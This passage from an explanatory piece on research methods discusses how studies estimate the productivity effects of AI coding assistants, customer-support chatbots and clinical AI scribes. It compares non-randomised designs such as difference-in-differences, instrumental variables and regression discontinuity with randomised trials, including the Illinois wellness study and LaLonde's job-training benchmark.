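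The researchers suggest that messier code slowed later work. Their own model implies that this cannot be the whole explanation, since complexity would have had to increase several-fold to cancel the gain. They think many developers probably also became frustrated with Cursor and gave up on it. As evidence, they point out that output was still higher in later months when someone had edited the Cursor settings. But editing the settings requires a commit, so those months were active by definition.

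The same problem affects the adoption month. By this study's definition, a project can adopt Cursor only in a month when someone is working on it, while a comparison project may be dormant. The researchers repeated the analysis using only months with at least one commit, and then only months with at least ten. The effects were smaller but followed the same pattern. These checks don't rule out bursts of work. If developers tend to set up Cursor when they are about to build something big, output will jump that month and return to normal when they finish, whether or not Cursor helps. The months before adoption passed the usual tests, but those tests can't detect a burst that starts with adoption.

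Developers' gains did not fade in the same way at the company with the doubling target or at Microsoft, where Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no clear decline over four months. They suggest two reasons for the difference. The agents they studied were newer than the version of Cursor in the open-source study, and they followed individual engineers, whereas a project's average gain can fall as less enthusiastic contributors adopt the tool after the keen ones. A third possible reason is that usage logs date adoption more accurately than a settings file, which developers may add at the start of a burst of work.

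Open-source records also miss some users. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents. It found traces in the files of about 12% of projects, and the total rose to about 22% when it included traces in commits. Users can switch off the traces in commits, so the true share may be higher. Hidden users among the comparison projects probably do not explain why Cursor's gains vanished within two months, because those projects would have had to adopt AI very suddenly.

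### Coding agents and earlier use of AI

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), three of the same researchers, asked whether coding agents help less where people already use AI. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by a coding agent, which was mostly in mid-2025. They split adopters into 401 projects with no sign of an AI code editor and 117 that had used one before, and matched each group to non-adopters with a similar history.

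| Average change after adopting agents | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The difference in commits between the two groups is larger than chance alone would usually produce. It is consistent with the idea that the first AI tool brings most of the gain. If so, an employer that already supplies an editor such as Cursor should expect less from adding an agent. But projects that had already used an AI editor were also much more prominent, with a median of 423 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) compared with 68 for the others. Stricter reviews or the habits of long-standing contributors may have limited their gains, and the study cannot separate those influences from earlier AI use.

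The size of the gain among newcomers to AI is also doubtful because Agarwal and colleagues counted a project as an adopter only if agents eventually submitted at least ten PRs to it, while comparison projects had no such minimum. A project that went quiet soon after trying an agent would be excluded from the adopters, but an equally quiet comparison project would stay in. This makes adopters look more productive even if agents add nothing. Some of the complexity and warning measures also differed significantly before adoption, which the researchers acknowledge is a concern.

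### A change of habits in the month of adoption

Like ANCOVA and matching, an event study cannot separate the effect of a tool from the effect of a resolution to work differently that begins when the worker adopts it. Either would produce no difference before adoption and a lasting gain after it. Month intercepts cannot remove this error, because people change their habits in different months. The newer estimators cannot remove it either, because they correct the choice of comparison group but don't account for why people adopted.

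Ghanem and colleagues divide the bias of difference-in-differences into a part that comes from people's circumstances before adoption and a part that comes from what changes afterwards. Records from before adoption can help estimate the first part but contain no direct evidence about the second.

At the company with the doubling target, managers' output rose by 86% when they adopted AI, about twice the gain among senior engineers. The researchers interpret this as AI allowing managers who had written little code to contribute more. But some managers may have already decided to return to programming, and the records would look the same because they too would have installed the tools and started submitting PRs.

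## Adoption decided by something other than the worker

When a budget, a cut-off or a ban determines who has an AI tool, access no longer depends on workers' motivation. For example, if a company hands out licences on dates that employees cannot choose, managers who have decided to write code again cannot time their adoption to match. The evaluator still has to find out how someone else made the decision, but one rule is easier to investigate than hundreds of private choices.

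### Licences for one office first

Suppose a company has two similar offices and gives one of them licences for a coding assistant six months before the other. In the first office, 60% of programmers use the assistant. In the second, 10% use it and pay for it themselves. Programmers average 10.5 pull requests a week in the first office and 10.0 in the second.

Comparing users with non-users would bring back selection bias, since people who buy their own assistant are probably unusually keen. Comparing the two offices avoids this if both have the same mix of people:

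| Share of each office | With a company licence | Without one | Contribution to the gap in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Use the assistant | Use the assistant | None |
| 50% | Use the assistant | Do not use it | 0.5 × effect |
| 40% | Do not use it | Do not use it | None |

The keen tenth can be as productive as they like without affecting the result, because each office has equally many of them and they use the assistant in both. The whole gap comes from the half of the staff who use the assistant only when the company supplies it. Therefore

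effect = difference in output ÷ difference in use = (10.5 − 10.0) ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.0 PR a week.

The licence is an instrument because it changes tool use and affects output only through that use. The estimate of 1.0 is the average effect on people whose use the licence changed. It may be wrong for the keen tenth and for the 40% who would not open the assistant even with a licence. The calculation also assumes that getting a licence discourages nobody from using the assistant. If nobody could use the assistant without a company licence, every user would be someone whose use the licence changed, so the estimate would be the average effect on all adopters.

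The figure is wrong if the favoured office also got something else that affected output. Suppose its programmers took a course on reviewing code, which raised everyone's output by 0.2 PRs a week whether or not they used the assistant. The assistant then accounts for only 0.3 of the gap, and its true effect is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. An evaluator who doesn't know about the course will still calculate 1.0.

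Dividing by the difference in use doubles the error from 0.2 to 0.4. If the licences had raised use by only 10 percentage points, the same course would have added 2 PRs to the estimate. The error would be just as large if the first office had already been ahead by 0.2 PRs, but the evaluator could use earlier records to subtract that lead, which isn't possible for the effect of the course.

### Training places for customer-support agents

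*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studies an assistant that suggested replies to customer-support agents during text chats at a large American software company. The assistant used GPT-3, a language model that is now very old. A shortage of training places set the pace of the rollout, because agents first had to attend a three-hour session and only two people ran the sessions, alongside their other jobs. The company had also capped the number of agents who could have the assistant. The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 had it at some point, and most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021.

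Managers, not the agents themselves, chose whom to send to each session. According to the assistant's vendor, managers spread each team across several sessions so that customers would not have to wait, which has little to do with agents' skill. But even before they got the assistant, the agents who later received it resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Either managers favoured stronger agents or the assistant went mainly to stronger offices.

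| Comparison | Extra problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Agents with the assistant and agents who never had it | 0.8 |
| The same, adjusted for month and location | 0.47 |
| Also adjusted for each agent's usual level and months in the job | 0.30 |
| Using the first start date in the agent's team as an instrument | 0.55 |

The main estimate is a gain of 0.30 problems solved an hour, or 15%. Adjusting for months in the job matters because new recruits replaced agents who left, and even recruits without the assistant improved from about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 within eight to ten months.

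These adjustments cannot correct for managers picking agents they expected to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used the date when the first person in an agent's team, at the same office and employer, got access. A manager's choice between two members of a team does not affect that date. The resulting estimate was nearly twice as high as the main one, though it should have been lower if managers' choices had inflated the main estimate.

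That is some reassurance about favouritism, but it leaves a large gap between the two methods' estimates to explain. The methods gave almost the same results for chat length and chats per hour, so the difference lies in the share of problems resolved. Subcontractors did not record that share consistently, and differences in record-keeping between teams may have affected it. The instrument also does not correct for bias if better-run teams started first.

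The company had randomised about 50 agents in a pilot in August 2020, but the researchers had no data identifying the control group. They instead compared the pilot's users with all agents who lacked the assistant. The results were similar, but this comparison lost the benefit of randomisation.

### A cut-off for free Copilot

Some rules give a tool to everyone on one side of a cut-off. When GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June 2022, it charged individuals $10 a month but gave free access to maintainers of open-source projects that ranked highly enough. GitHub kept the ranking formula and the cut-off secret. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* to study how Copilot changed what maintainers did.

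Their method, regression discontinuity, compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Maintainers who barely qualified should resemble those who barely missed out, since nobody could aim for a line they could not see. The researchers fitted

share of activity spent coding = a + jump × eligible + b × rank + c × eligible × rank + error.

"Eligible" is 1 for maintainers who qualified and 0 for the rest, and rank is the number of places from the cut-off. The terms with b and c allow coding to change gradually with rank, at a different rate on each side. The jump is the gap between the two fitted lines at the cut-off, where rank is zero.

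Hoffmann and colleagues studied maintainers ranked within 100 places of the cut-off. They found no suspicious crowding on the side with free access, and no jump in maintainers' other characteristics at the cut-off.

The estimate applies only to people near the eligibility cutoff. Maintainers of the most famous projects all qualified, so there are no similar people without free access to compare them with. Extending the fitted lines that far from the cutoff would be guesswork, and the effect probably varies, because maintainers with fewer followers or less time on GitHub changed their work more than others.

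Free access raised the share of maintainers who ever used Copilot by 6.1 percentage points, from about 10%. Coding's share of their activity rose by 5.4 points, from about 44%. Project management, which includes handling bug reports and reviewing other people's changes, fell by 10 points, from about 40%.

Copilot is unlikely to have caused changes this large. Dividing the fall in project management by the rise in use, as in the example of the two offices, gives 10 ÷ 0.061, or a fall of about 163 percentage points for each person who became a user because of free access, but a share can't fall by more than 100 points. Free access may also have led people who would have paid for Copilot to use it more. But even if the effect is spread over all the eligible users, about 16% of maintainers, each would have had to cut project management by 62 points, when the average maintainer started at 40.

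The teamwork figures are even stranger. Eligible maintainers worked with 17 fewer people than the usual 22. If 16% of maintainers accounted for that drop, each would have had to lose more than 100 collaborators. Copilot use grew during the two years of data, but it would have had to grow several-fold to make these results plausible.

Something else may have changed at the cut-off, or straight lines may fit the relationship with rank poorly. The study may also understate the role of chance. Its F statistic, which measures how clearly Copilot use jumps at the cut-off, is about 17 with one observation per maintainer and above 430 with a separate observation for each maintainer in each week. Repeated weeks from the same people should not add nearly that much information.

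The data also cover only public projects. About 46% of Copilot use fell in weeks when the person did no public work, so some of the apparent changes could come from people moving work between public and private projects.

### Bans and outages

In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks from the end of March, a date no programmer chose. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared GitHub users in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, the Italian users' output fell by around half over two working days and then recovered.

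ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Even if 30% of Italian programmers had depended on it and all stopped work, output would have fallen by only about 30%, so the block itself can hardly explain the whole drop. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that the use of tools to bypass the block rose, which weakens the comparison because the people who relied on ChatGPT most had the most reason to evade the ban. In their later analysis of more than 36,000 users, however, less experienced programmers briefly produced more without ChatGPT, and experienced ones got less routine work done.

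Outages are just as sudden, but people may keep what they have learned from a tool when it stops working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined periods when a customer-support assistant failed. Compared with before they had the assistant, agents finished chats 10% to 15% faster when it was working and 15% to 25% faster during outages. An evaluator who compared outages with normal hours would wrongly conclude that the assistant was useless, or even slowed agents slightly.

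Learning is a reasonable explanation. Agents who had only a month's experience with the assistant gained little during outages, while those with three months' experience gained more. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different problems during them.

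In an experiment at the retailer Alibaba, Ni and colleagues found a related effect within single conversations. Customer-service agents with an AI assistant also replied faster in later parts of a chat, where the assistant no longer operated, perhaps because a better diagnosis at the start made the rest easier. Whatever the reason, comparing moments with and without a tool can miss much of its benefit. A longer interruption could show how long such benefits last. One example is Microsoft's planned withdrawal of Claude Code licences, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues left out of their 2026 study.

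### Employers who encourage chatbots

Employers differ in whether they encourage staff to use AI chatbots, and most workers have little say in that policy. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used these differences to study pay in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Among similar workers, encouragement raised the share who had used a chatbot for work from 47% to 83%.

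By June 2024, earnings had changed no differently for workers whose employers encouraged chatbots than for other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended the records to December 2024 in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* and again found effects close to zero on earnings and hours. Chatbot users already earned 4% to 9% more than other workers before ChatGPT, and comparing changes over time rules out an average effect on their earnings of more than 2%. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they relied only on differences in employers' policies, but that comparison estimates the effect on users less precisely. A 1% difference in pay between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't would imply an effect of almost 3% on the workers whose use the policy changed.

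Encouragement is an imperfect instrument because employers who encourage chatbots tend to be younger and more productive, although measured firm characteristics explain only 1.3% of the differences in policy within an occupation. Many of these employers also provide other help (61% have a company chatbot and 39% offer training), which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the chatbots themselves. But higher productivity and extra training should raise pay, so they are unlikely to explain the finding of no effect. A real gain would be hidden only if pay at the encouraging employers would otherwise have grown more slowly than at the others.

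A zero effect on pay is weak evidence about output. Most users spend the time they save on other tasks at work, so their recorded hours stay the same. Pay usually changes only at an annual negotiation, and for teachers it depends largely on collective agreements. An employer who doesn't know that a chatbot helped has no particular reason to offer a raise.

Workers' own estimates suggest that only 3% to 7% of the time they saved turned into higher earnings. Users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, which at those rates would raise pay by 0.1% or 0.2%, far too little to detect. Even the 15% gain at the customer-support company would raise pay by only about 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the earnings data cannot confirm these rates. The link between such gains and pay is probably stronger where pay depends directly on performance, as at the customer-support company,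 where managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's income.

The Danish data also show how differences in adoption that workers did not choose can cast doubt on an apparent effect. Since ChatGPT's launch, users have been more likely than non-users to move into a new occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help newcomers gain expertise, but also mention that people who have just changed occupation may find chatbots especially useful. The second explanation fits better with the finding that such moves were no more common at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, where far more people used them.

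### Drawing lots for part of a rollout

Managers at the customer-support company had to train agents in some order, and they could have chosen that order at random without reducing the number who got the assistant. Any employer with a waiting list can do the same. If 200 programmers ask for a licence and the company can supply 50 a month, it can draw the order at random and compare the first 50 with the 150 still waiting. All of them wanted the tool, so the groups do not differ in keenness. If managers insist that certain people go first, the company can give those people licences outside the draw and leave them out of the comparison.

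When Microsoft began selling Copilot for its Office programs, it limited companies to a small number of licences. Some companies chose which workers got them by random draw and agreed to keep to the result for six months.

The evaluator should compare everyone who won a place with everyone still waiting, including winners who never opened the tool. Dropping those winners would bring back selection bias, because the remaining winners would all have chosen to use the tool. Dividing the difference in output by the difference in use gives the effect on people whose use the draw changed. In the example, everyone has a licence after four months, so the lottery cannot measure longer-term effects. Telling people only shortly beforehand when they will get a licence would give them less chance to save up suitable tasks for the tool.

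Where colleagues share code and advice, the company can randomly choose the order in which whole teams start. Each month, the evaluator compares teams that have the tool with teams that are still waiting, using one of the newer staggered estimators. The number of teams matters a great deal. With only two, the team that was going to improve more anyway will go first half the time, making even a useless tool look effective. With six teams, three of which start early, there are 20 possible draws, so the most flattering one has a 5% chance. With twelve teams, six of which start early, there are 924 possible draws. The two-office example has the same weakness, because even if a fair coin toss decided which office got the tool, the result would depend largely on luck.

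When everyone already has the tool, an employer can randomise encouragement to use it. Suppose a random half of the staff are invited to a one-hour session on the assistant. If 70% of the invited staff then use it, compared with 55% of the others, and the invited staff average 10.12 PRs a week instead of 10.00, the estimated effect is 0.12 ÷ 0.15 = 0.8 PRs a week for the people whom the invitation persuaded. Nobody has to give up the tool, so this design avoids the objection that METR's second trial faced.

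An invitation that raises use by 15 percentage points requires about 44 times as many people (1 ÷ 0.15²) to reach the same precision as a trial in which everyone offered the tool uses it and nobody else does. If encouragement raised use by 36 points, as it seems to in Denmark, the company would need about eight times as many. A small firm is therefore unlikely to learn much from a reminder email.

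The session must also affect output only through use of the assistant. If it includes general programming advice, the estimate will be too high, so the company could give that advice to everyone. The measure of use must also capture what the session changed. Suppose most people already used the assistant occasionally, and the session raised their use from two days a week to four. The share of users would barely change, so dividing the gain in output by that change would greatly exaggerate the effect. Dividing by the change in days of use would instead give the gain per extra day.

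## Non-randomised estimates set beside randomised ones

Evaluators can also use random assignment to check the other designs. Once a trial has estimated a programme's effect, they can apply a non-randomised method to the same people and see how far its estimate is from the trial's.

### The Illinois wellness study

The clearest workplace check of this kind involved a wellness programme rather than an AI tool. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020) tested a programme at the University of Illinois, similar to those many American employers run in the hope of healthier staff and lower medical bills. They recruited 4,834 employees in 2016 and offered the programme to 3,300 of them, chosen at random. Those employees could have a health screening, fill in a questionnaire about their habits and join activities such as tai chi or weight-management classes, with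 cash rewards for most steps. The other 1,534 could not take part. The participants were the 56% of those offered the programme who completed the screening and questionnaire in the first year.

Before the programme began, participants were already healthier than people who turned the offer down. In the previous year, their medical care had cost $115 a month less, a gap equal to 24% of average spending, and they had gone to the campus gym about two more times a year.

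Jones and colleagues analysed the first year's data in two ways. The randomised analysis compares everyone offered the programme with everyone who was not, then divides the difference by the share who took part, as in the example of the two offices. The other analysis ignores the control group and compares participants with those who declined, which is all an employer could do after offering a programme to everybody. Aaron Carroll's column about the study gives average gym visits for the year. People offered the programme went 5.8 times and the control group 5.9 times. Within the group offered the programme, participants went 7.4 times and decliners 3.8 times, which would look like a success without the control group.

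| First-year outcome | Participants compared with decliners | The same, adjusted | Randomised estimate | The same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits a year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Medical spending a month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 | +$52 |
| Entered a local running event | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | +0.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Left the university | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.2 points | −2.3 points |

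For the adjusted columns, an algorithm chose controls from a long list that included pay, earlier outcomes, and survey answers about health. Adjustment removed between a fifth and three fifths of the apparent benefits. None of the randomised estimates in the table differs significantly from zero. The contrast for spending is less certain than it looks because the adjusted estimate of −$104 has a margin of error of about ±$121. But the non-randomised estimate is more favourable to the programme for all four outcomes.

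The published figures also allow a rough difference-in-differences calculation. Participants spent $115 a month less than decliners before the programme and $137 less afterwards, so the estimated effect is −$22. For gym visits, the gap grew from 2.2 to 3.5, or about +1.3. Both estimates are closer to the randomised ones than the adjusted comparisons are, probably because one year's medical spending is a noisy measure of a person's health, so a regression predicts that much of the earlier gap will fade, and here it did not. However, the margins of error are wide, and neither method reproduces the randomised estimates. People who had just resolved to get fit may have signed up for a screening and gone to the gym more, with or without the programme.

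Jones and colleagues also collected 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programmes affect medical spending and absence from work. The 95% confidence intervals from their Illinois trial rule out 94 of these (84%), including 21 of the 22 that came from randomised trials, so the 84% is not an error rate for non-randomised studies. Some of the other programmes may have worked better, and publication bias may also explain some of the difference. Using the 40 earlier studies that reported standard errors, Jones and colleagues estimate that insignificant results were about a third as likely to be published as significant ones. The two analyses of the same employees are therefore better evidence about selection than the 84%.

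### What carries over to AI tools

The Illinois study gives a reason to doubt comparisons between people who accept an offer and people who decline it, even within one workforce and with many controls. Its result for leaving the university is especially relevant, because employees who already plan to leave have little reason to attend a screening or learn a new coding assistant. Records from before the offer would not reveal those plans. These employees' output may also fall in their last months, which would make the assistant's users look better by comparison.

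The size of the bias in the wellness programme estimates does not carry over to AI tools. The programme had no detectable effect on these outcomes, so nearly all of the apparent benefit was selection. An AI scribe drafts the notes whose writing time the evaluator measures, so it can affect that outcome much more directly. Hospitals and software companies also have months of detailed logs for each worker, which predict the next month's work better than one year of medical bills predicts the next year's bills.

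The direction of selection may differ too. Illinois participants were healthier than people who declined, but not more productive by the available measures. They had taken slightly more sick leave and were 6 percentage points less likely to work over 50 hours a week. At Microsoft, engineers who adopted command-line agents tended to have higher past output. An evaluator has to check the direction of selection for each outcome and tool.

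### When adjustment succeeds

Economists have been running this kind of check since 1986, when Robert LaLonde used a randomised trial of an American job-training programme to test the standard methods of the time. He kept the trainees but replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys. In the trial, training raised men's earnings by $886. With the survey groups, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative.

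The survey groups were a poor match. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before the programme, while those in the two main survey groups had averaged $14,000 and $19,000. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with modern methods on a subset of 185 trainees whose earnings were known for two earlier years. The trial's answer for these men was a gain of $1,794. They used two survey groups and, for each, also tried dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group:

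| Comparison group | Estimates using everyone | Estimates after dropping poor matches | Trial's answer for the people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | All positive, several close to $1,794 | Centred near the trial's answer | $1,911 |
| Second survey | $4 to $2,420 | All negative | $306, not significant |

Dropping poor matches made the methods' estimates agree with each other, whether or not they agreed with the trial's. For the second survey, the difference from the trial could be due to chance. Imbens and Xu therefore put less weight on the choice between modern methods than on the two conditions matching needs: overlap, and no unmeasured differences that affect both adoption and the outcome.

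Imbens and Xu looked for unmeasured differences by running a placebo test that treated 1975 earnings as the outcome, although the training came later. Every method found a large negative "effect" with both surveys. The close match with the first survey was therefore probably luck, and a researcher without the trial could not have known that the answer was right.

Their example of data that pass is a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded earnings for six years before a win. The long record captured much of what made winners of large and small prizes different, and it also supplied several placebo outcomes.

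Company records usually meet the overlap condition much better than LaLonde's surveys did, because adopters and non-adopters work for the same employer and appear in the same logs. But this was also true of the employees in Illinois, and adjustment still did not remove all the bias there. A company has the best chance of a reliable estimate if it combines a long record of each worker's output with good knowledge of why people adopted, and runs placebo tests before trusting the result.

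Non-randomised methods also recover average effects more easily than effects on particular kinds of people. With the first survey, one method came close to the trial's average effect. However, its estimates for individual trainees ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while estimates from the trial's data ranged from −$236 to $3,817. This is a reason for caution about subgroup results in non-randomised AI studies, such as Pearlman and colleagues' finding that Chicago's scribe saved time for women but not for men.

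### Trials of AI scribes

Researchers have studied AI scribes with and without random assignment, though mostly in different hospitals. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual. Over two months, Nabla reduced time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX reduced it by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

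The physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. If the whole saving came from those visits, and they were otherwise typical, Nabla cut note time by about 32% per visit and DAX by about 5%. A hospital where clinicians used Nabla twice as often might save nearly 20% of note time overall.

In a trial by Afshar and colleagues, 66 practitioners all received a scribe during a 24-week period, but a random draw decided when each started. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, report that the scribe reduced time on notes by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, with an interval from 10 to 33 minutes. Use was probably higher than in the Lukac trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025), which describes the preparations for the Afshar trial, puts typical use at 65% of eligible notes.

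### The five-institution study

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these non-randomised studies. It covers 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. The 1,809 counted as adopters are those who received access to a scribe, whether or not they used it, which makes the estimate more like a trial's comparison of everyone assigned a scribe with everyone who was not. At four of the five institutions, clinicians chose whether to have access.

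The researchers used difference-in-differences with an intercept for each clinician and each month. Adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time (interval 13.7 to 18.3), a reduction of 10.0%. Total time in the record system fell by 13.4 minutes, and work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

This result depends heavily on the comparison group. In the simple averages, adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 hours to 2.57, while non-adopters' rose from 2.55 to 2.66, so half of the difference between the two changes came from non-adopters getting slower. These averages understate the adopters' own improvement, because the "after" period starts when the first clinician at each institution got a scribe. One health system, Mass General Brigham, supplied 74% of the non-adopters but only 21% of the adopters, so a change in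 its working practices could have distorted the estimate.

This is less worrying because the results were similar when the researchers left out each institution in turn, and when they compared adopters only with clinicians who adopted later. Regression to the mean is also unlikely to explain the whole saving. Adopters started with about 8 more minutes of documentation than non-adopters, and even if that entire gap had been temporary, its disappearance would account for only half of the 16 minutes saved.

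The study also found that adopters had 0.49 more visits a week than expected. Their weekly visits fell from 28.2 to 26.8, but non-adopters' fell further, from 26.3 to 24.5. Clinicians who expected to stay busy may have been more likely to ask for a scribe. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found a gain of 0.80 visits a week at the University of California, San Francisco, but that hospital system is also one of the five, so this is not independent confirmation. They name self-selection as a limitation and call for randomised evidence.

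### The estimates in comparable units

The studies measure time per day, per visit or per eight scheduled hours, so the easiest common unit is the percentage of note-writing time saved. The comparison also includes two smaller non-randomised results. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* followed physicians in one medical group and found that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day compared with before. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a review, describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 among non-users. Time fell by 0.5 minutes among users, but the difference-in-differences is only 0.2 minutes.

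| Study | Randomised? | Saving as reported | Share of note time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Yes | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | Yes | 1.7%, not significant | 1.7% |
| Afshar and colleagues | Yes | 22 minutes a day | About 13%* |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | No | 16.0 minutes per 8 scheduled hours | 10.0% |
| Pearlman and colleagues | No | 15.9% per appointment | 15.9% |
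| Frequent users in one medical group | No | 13.6 minutes a day | About 8%* |
| The 3,442 physicians | No | 0.2 minutes per visit | About 4% |

*These conversions assume eight scheduled hours a day and 161 minutes of documentation, the baseline for adopters in the five-institution study. If practitioners in the Afshar trial saw patients for only six hours a day, their 22 minutes would equal 29 minutes per eight hours, or 18%. The 4% is also rough, because the published averages are rounded to a tenth of a minute, so the true difference could be from nearly zero to 0.4 minutes.

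The non-randomised estimates run from about 4% to 16% and the randomised ones from about 2% to 13% or more, so the non-randomised estimates are not consistently larger. If selection typically doubled or tripled the apparent benefit of a scribe, the gap between the two sets would probably be wider.

But the comparison is too crude to detect a moderate bias. Nabla's interval of 1.8% to 17.2% includes the five-institution estimate of 10.0%, but it would also include 5% or 15%. The products also differ. Clinicians at the five institutions used DAX, Abridge or Ambience, and only DAX was in the Lukac trial, where it had little effect. Differences in how often clinicians used the scribes could hide a bias or create the appearance of one.

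### Volunteers in trials

Trial participants may also be volunteers. Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) recruited 160 volunteers for *Comparing ambient scribes* and randomised the order in which they used two products. Random assignment prevents volunteering from biasing the comparison within a trial, but it does not make the volunteers typical of other clinicians. The trial estimates the effect on people who want the tool, much as a good non-randomised study estimates the effect on adopters.

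The Illinois researchers could measure selection into their study because they had records for all 12,459 employees they invited. Those who joined had lower medical spending than those who ignored the invitation (roughly $480 a month compared with $579), and about 11% had entered a local running event, compared with 7%. This selection happened before the random draw and resembled the selection into the programme. In METR's second trial of AI coding tools, selection probably lowered the estimated benefit, since some of the developers with most to gain refused to risk being assigned to work without AI.

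### The three-company Copilot trials

The largest randomised evidence for coding assistants is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from trials run between September 2022 and December 2023, when GitHub Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines as a person typed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines these trials, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose who got access, while the manufacturer randomly chose when each team got it.

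Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. This is wide for such a large sample, partly because developers' output varied a great deal, with no pull requests in many weeks, and partly because few people used the tool at first. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails the following February raised this to 42.5%, but in April the company ended the trial early because developers in the control group were asking for access.

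The estimate uses the random offer as an instrument, so it describes people who used Copilot because they were offered it. It also varied by measure, with commits rising by 14%, which could be chance, and code compilations rising by 38%.

### Why old trials cannot check new estimates

The 26% is close to the 24% that Microsoft's researchers estimated for adopters of command-line agents in early 2026 by comparing them with non-adopters. This similarity does not show that selection bias in the newer study is small, because the true effect of a 2026 agent could differ from 26%. The newer estimate would be 14 percentage points too high if the true effect were 10%, or 16 points too low if it were 40%.

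The studies differ in more than the tool. Developers in the 2022 control group had hardly any AI help, while engineers without an agent in 2026 could still use Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is a gain over a workplace that already had AI. Microsoft's developers, many of whom wrote little code, averaged 0.86 PRs a week before the Copilot trial, while the 2026 study included only engineers who had merged at least two PRs in four weeks. The amount of work in each PR may also differ between the studies, if using an agent affects it.

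The same problem arises with the other recent estimates, which range from 14% to 46% for adopters at the company that ordered its developers to double their output. A difference between one of these estimates and the Copilot trial results could come from the design, the tool, the year or the measure, and the two numbers alone are not enough to separate these causes.

Randomised estimates disagree with each other for similar reasons. METR's first trial found in 2025 that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although the tools were newer than in the Copilot trials. The developers, the code and the outcome all differed from those in the Copilot trials. Selection into tool use does not explain the disagreement, since access was randomised in both cases.

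### Getting both estimates from one workforce

A proper test would compute the randomised and non-randomised estimates for the same tool, workforce, period and measure, as the Illinois study did. Tata 1mg came close with its AI code reviewer. The tool showed a benefit in a controlled test but not in a before-and-after comparison, although the two covered different periods.

*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes how the team behind the Afshar trial used difference-in-differences to monitor time on notes while introducing the scribe, before the trial began. An estimate from that phase could be compared with the trial's estimate of 22 minutes. Both would cover the same product and hospital system, but in different weeks.

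A better test of non-randomised methods uses data from a trial in which some people ignore the tool they are offered. At Microsoft, for example, more than half of the developers offered Copilot had still not signed up two weeks after the reminders. An evaluator could compare those who signed up with those who did not, first without adjustment and then with difference-in-differences, ANCOVA and matching. These estimates could be checked against the one from the random offer over the same months, provided that the offer affected output only through use of Copilot.

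The trial has to be large enough for the check to be informative. Lukac and colleagues had about 80 physicians in each group and a margin of error of nearly 8 percentage points. They would have needed roughly 750 per group to reduce the margin to 2.5 points, which would make a bias of 5 points hard to miss. The Illinois study had larger groups than that, but its estimates for medical spending were still imprecise.
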